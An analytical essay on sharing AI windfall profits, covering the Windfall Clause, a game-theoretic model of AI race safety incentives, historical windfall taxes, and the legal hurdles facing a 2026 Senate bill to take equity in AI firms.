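O'Keefe and colleagues point out, as an argument for signing, that a firm gains goodwill from its employees and the public immediately but pays only if a windfall arrives, perhaps decades later. This argument also fails for a firm already above the threshold, because it starts paying in the first year.

They add that a firm's willingness to sign should count as evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. They mean this to reassure firms that fear signing will look like a boast, but it also implies that the clause will attract firms that are unlikely to earn a windfall. Suppose nine firms each have a 1 percent chance of a windfall and a tenth has a 40 percent chance. If only the nine sign, the clause covers about 18 percent of the expected number of windfalls.

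Company law is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and they take the limit on tax deductions for gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion. An incumbent's promise is more like an option that already pays out, so its directors would have to defend the actual cost. Under the illustrative schedule they easily could. Nvidia would give away about 0.5 percent of its profit, and the share would not reach 10 percent until profit reached 1.9 percent of GWP, or about $2.4 trillion. (Taxable income can be much lower than reported profit, which would bring the limit closer.)

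An incumbent may still sign because it fears a worse outcome, such as nationalisation. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and worried that the government might nationalise it. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars, to spend on social welfare. The governor refused the cheque to avoid drawing attention to the company's profits.

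AI companies may be making a similar calculation. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Sam Altman met Senator Sanders after the bill's announcement and agreed in principle to some public ownership, though not to 50 percent. Altman and President Trump then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary plan. Suppose the owners of a $1 trillion company see a 5 percent chance of a law that would take half of it. Their expected loss is $25 billion, so they would gain by giving away 2 percent of the company, or $20 billion, if that removed the threat.

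Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such a deal a bribe to stall regulation and warn that a later administration could undo it. The company also takes a risk, because a contract cannot stop Congress from passing the law anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed tax should replace the clause, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. That would make signing safer for incumbents, the firms most likely to pay twice.

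### A model of who signs

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more hopeful that likely winners would sign. They add the clause to an earlier model of a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and find that firms often gain by signing, even when they know who is ahead.

In the model, each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing firm, where the enmity e measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

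When every firm knows every firm's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second firm. If Δ is at least e, it chooses full safety. A leader with a small lead therefore takes large risks, because being more careful would let the second firm overtake it.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms value the donated part at 1 − d, where d is smaller if they like the causes that receive the money. Winning is now worth less and losing is less painful, since part of a rival's prize goes to those causes. In effect, e shrinks to

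e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and the leader can afford to be more careful.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.3. If d is 0.25, a pledge of 47 percent of the prize is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. The rival's payoff rises to 0.62. The leader's rises to 0.88, even though it gives up almost half the prize, because it no longer risks losing all of it in a disaster.

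Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can stay out and benefit from the others' caution. They compare two signing dates. At the earlier date, firms do not yet know their own capabilities or anyone else's. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, a firm's expected payoff without the clause is 0.58, and both firms will pledge the entire prize if d is below 0.42. Firms become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous, for instance because more firms join or their capabilities are closer.

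In the late case, all capabilities are public, and the leader is the firm that needs persuading. If the leader's safety level without the clause is s, and s is below 1, then some pledge will make it both fully safe and better off whenever d is below 1/(1 + s). That limit is at least 0.5, so in this example a firm that knows the capabilities will accept some causes it would have liked too little to accept before. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that sign early will have no incentive to leave once they learn who is ahead.

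This conclusion is too strong. Bova and colleagues' own derivation shows that a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gains nothing from the clause and loses part of its prize. In their main example with two firms, the leader is that far ahead in 56 percent of races. If both firms had pledged everything early and d were 0.25, the leader would prefer no clause in 66 percent of races. With five firms, the leader would choose full safety without the clause in only 24 percent of races. The clause is therefore credible mainly in close races with many firms, and least credible when one firm dominates.

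The model also leaves out existing profits, because it assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Suppose the leader in the worked example already had a business worth k times the prize, which the disaster would not affect, and the clause took 47 percent of that too. Signing would cost it about 0.12k and still gain it 0.28, so it would sign unless that business was worth more than 2.4 times the prize. Existing profits are therefore a small obstacle to signing for a laboratory that expects transformative AI to be worth far more than everything it now sells.

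Nvidia is different because it sells chips to many of the competitors and can profit whichever of them wins, so it has no lead to protect. It would benefit from a safer race, like everyone else, but it could hope for that without signing. If the contract defined suppliers as competitors, Nvidia's refusal to sign would keep the clause from taking effect for anyone.

### Six remedies for one incumbent

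Suppose a scheme takes 20 percent of annual profit above $100 billion. Cedar, a hypothetical incumbent, averaged $125 billion in annual profit over the four years before the scheme began and earns $150 billion in its first year, including $20 billion from AI. Maple, a hypothetical entrant, earns nothing that year. In the fifth year, both firms earn $250 billion, and AI accounts for $120 billion of Cedar's profit and all of Maple's. Cedar's invested capital grows from $500 billion in the first year to $1 trillion in the fifth, when Maple's is $400 billion.

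The table gives what each firm owes, in billions of dollars. Maple never owes anything in the first year.

| Rule | Cedar, first year | Cedar, fifth year | Maple, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of profit above $100 billion | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Higher threshold: $200 billion | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Baseline: exempt 120% of average past profit, if that is more than $100 billion | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Normal return: first subtract 8% of invested capital from profit | 2 | 14 | 23.6 |
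| AI gains only: count only profit from AI | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Phase-in: a rate of 4%, rising by 4 points a year | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Likelier winner: Cedar signs at 10% | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Only the phase-in and a higher threshold treat the two firms alike in the fifth year, but the higher threshold cuts their combined payment from $60 billion to $20 billion. It may also solve the problem only briefly, since a fast-growing incumbent will soon pass the new threshold too.

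If only AI gains count, Maple owes more than seven times as much as Cedar, even though the two firms earn the same. Cedar owes less because it can earn $100 billion from AI before it owes anything, on top of the $130 billion it earns elsewhere. A drafter can correct this by taking 20 percent of either a firm's AI profit or the part of its total profit above $100 billion, whichever is smaller. Cedar would then owe $4 billion in the first year and $24 billion in the fifth, and Maple would still owe $30 billion. Both versions require the firm to separate its AI profit from the rest, which leads to disputes.

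Subtracting a normal return is attractive in theory because it limits the levy to profit beyond what investors needed to earn, but it favours Cedar, whose data centres appear in its accounts as capital. Maple's most valuable assets are its models, which hardly count as capital because accounting rules make it deduct most of its research spending at once. A firm can also enlarge its exemption by building assets it does not need, though with a 20 percent levy, each $100 billion of extra capital saves only $1.6 billion a year.

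The phase-in gives shareholders time to adjust without giving these firms a permanent privilege. It encourages firms to take profits early, while the rate is low, which may help the recipients by getting them something sooner. The risk is that the largest gains from AI arrive during the five-year phase-in, before the full rate applies.

As a last remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm more likely to earn a windfall might commit to a smaller share of it. They reason that the same promise costs such a firm more when it signs. If Cedar has a 50 percent chance of earning $250 billion in the fifth year and Maple has a 5 percent chance, the basic rule has an expected cost that year of $15 billion for Cedar and $1.5 billion for Maple. To make the costs equal, the drafter would have to cut Cedar's rate to 2 percent, which would reduce the two firms' combined expected payment from $16.5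 billion to $3 billion.

A smaller cut, like the one in the table, may be reasonable if the firm would not sign without it. But if better prospects bring better terms, a firm whose prospects are improving has a reason to wait before signing. The contract could prevent this by basing each firm's rate on its position on a fixed past date. It should not rely on the firm's own estimate of its chances, although a firm that exaggerated them to get a lower rate would at least have to explain to investors why it had told them something else.

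### Baselines in wartime and in 2022

Governments have often used baselines to tax exceptional profits without taxing ordinary ones. The United States introduced such a tax in October 1940, as it prepared for the Second World War. Each company could exempt either 95 percent of its average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or 8 percent of its invested capital.

Suppose three companies each earned $10 million. The first had averaged $8 million before the war, so it chose the earnings method and had $2.4 million of taxable excess. The second, a steelmaker, had done badly in the 1930s but had $80 million of capital, so it chose the capital method and had an excess of $3.6 million. The third was a young company that had averaged $500,000 and had $10 million of capital. It also did better under the capital method, but that exempted only $800,000 and left an excess of $9.2 million.

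The choice protected old companies with high profits or large factories, but did little for new ones. In 1941 the Treasury asked Congress to abolish the earnings method because it let companies that had been very profitable before the war escape the tax. Congress kept the method and later made the exemption more generous for companies that had been growing.

Congress increased the tax rate to 90 percent in 1942, and in the year to June 1945 the tax brought in about $11 billion, roughly a quarter of federal revenue. It also caused years of argument. A company could apply for relief if its profits from 1936 to 1939 had been abnormally low, but it had to prove what it would have earned in a normal year. Companies filed tens of thousands of applications, and the courts were still deciding cases in the 1950s, long after Congress had repealed the tax.

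When energy prices soared in 2022, the European Union based the threshold for its windfall levy only on each company's past profits. The levy applied to companies that made at least three-quarters of their sales from producing oil, gas or coal or from refining oil. For 2022, 2023 or both, they had to pay at least 33 percent of any taxable profit above 120 percent of their average for the four years from 2018. If two companies each made €30 billion in 2022, one that had averaged €20 billion would have owed about €2 billion at the minimum rate, while one that had averaged €5 billion would have owed about €7.9 billion.

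The European Commission expected the levy to raise about €25 billion. ExxonMobil, which estimated that the levy would cost it more than $2 billion, sued in December 2022. It argued that the levy was a tax and so needed unanimous approval from EU governments, which had adopted it by majority vote under emergency powers. The EU let member states substitute their own equivalent measures. Spain avoided baselines by charging large energy companies 1.2 percent of their sales, which raised about €1.6 billion in 2023.

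Unlike the war and the energy crisis, the AI boom has no clear starting date, so an AI company's past profits may be tiny or already inflated. Nvidia's operating profit averaged about $62 billion in the four financial years to January 2026. Based on that average, the EU's formula would exempt $75 billion, which is less than the Windfall Clause's first threshold of $128 billion, so using the formula would not help Nvidia. It would help a company that had earned enormous profits for many years, such as Aramco.

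Exempting old profits may be what a drafter wants if the aim is to share gains from AI. It makes little sense if the aim is to limit power, since a company can lobby as effectively with money from oil or advertising as with money from AI. Old profits also don't make a company less able to pay.

Two precautions would make a baseline less harmful. The baseline years should end before anyone proposes the scheme, or firms will raise their profits in those years, for instance by delaying research. If Cedar earned an extra $4 billion over its four baseline years, its average would rise by $1 billion and its exemption by $1.2 billion, saving it $240 million a year. The extra exemption should also shrink to zero over time. A permanent baseline lets Cedar earn $50 billion a year more than Maple before paying, which saves it $10 billion a year. If the extra exemption shrank by $10 billion each year,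 Cedar would owe nothing in the first year and $28 billion in the fifth, and from the sixth year it would follow the same rule as Maple.

### Taxing what people already own

A law can bind firms already above the threshold without their consent, but it has to satisfy the courts. One economic argument for taxing existing holdings more heavily than new ones is that a tax cannot discourage an investment already made. The 1980 American windfall tax on oil followed this logic, taxing most oil from existing fields at 70 percent and newly discovered oil at 30 percent. The argument depends on investors believing that the government will not do the same to their next investment.

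A levy on shares may also miss the people who made the gain. Suppose an early backer of an AI company buys shares at $1 each and sells them at $83, the price of Anthropic's shares in its public offering. If the government then takes half the company, the backer keeps the full $82 gain, while the buyer, who has gained nothing yet, loses about $41.50 a share. Supporters can reply that the public already paid for part of the industry's success. Ramzanali argues that, counting tax breaks and decades of government research, AI has almost certainly cost the government more than it has contributed.

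In the strict legal sense, a tax is retroactive only if it changes the consequences of something that happened before the law passed, so a tax on next year's profit from an old investment is not retroactive. American courts also allow some retroactive taxes. In 1994 the Supreme Court let Congress withdraw a deduction about a year after a taxpayer had relied on it, because Congress had a legitimate purpose and acted promptly. But in 1998 the Court protected Eastern Enterprises, a company that had left coal mining in 1965, from a 1992 law that made it pay for retired miners' health care.

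The Sanders bill, which reached the U.S. Senate in June 2026, covers tax years that begin after 2025, so sales from only a few months earlier, starting in January 2026, could count towards its threshold. The bill's lack of a baseline or phase-in is a more serious problem for incumbents. Companies already above the threshold when it passes get the same 90 days to comply as companies that cross it later. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square, a news service, that the levy could push companies abroad and would itself lower the valuations behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate.

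The strongest legal challenge would probably come under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that seizing half of the companies' stock violates this clause. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay fair market value, even for a stake worth $7 trillion.

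Taxes are the main exception to the rule that the government must compensate owners for property it takes. *Sharing the Algorithm* argues that a levy paid in new shares is a tax, since it dilutes existing shares without confiscating them. The article identifies the main hurdle as fungibility, meaning that an asset's units are interchangeable, as money's are. In the Eastern Enterprises case, a majority of the judges thought that a general duty to pay money was not a taking. No court has settled whether listed shares are close enough to money for the same reasoning to apply.

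Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But the Court narrowed that precedent in 2015, when it ruled that a federal programme could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without compensation. Raisins are as interchangeable as oyster shells, but the Court distinguished the two because Maryland's wild oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the farmers had grown the raisins themselves. The Sanders bill declares AI "a public resource", which may be an attempt to put it in the same category as the oysters. A court seems unlikely to extend that category to shares in a private company, although it might treat the bill differently because the raisin programme was not a tax.

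According to legal scholarship cited in *Sharing the Algorithm*, a levy looks more like a taking if it singles out particular owners, demands particular property or serves a particular purpose. The bill does well on the first test because it applies to every company above the threshold, but less well on the others because it demands new shares of every class and puts them in a dedicated fund. It would be legally safer to state the debt in dollars and let the company choose between cash and shares, as Saez and Zucman propose, because it would then be harder to argue that the government wants a specific asset. This works for a levy of 0.2 or 2.5 percent a year, but few companies could pay half their value in cash.

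Opponents could also argue that a levy on shares is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If two states had equal populations but one had ten times as much taxable stock, the other state's tax rate would have to be ten times as high. Such a tax would be impractical, so a ruling that the levy is a direct tax would end the scheme. A levy on future profits avoids this problem because the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from the rule.
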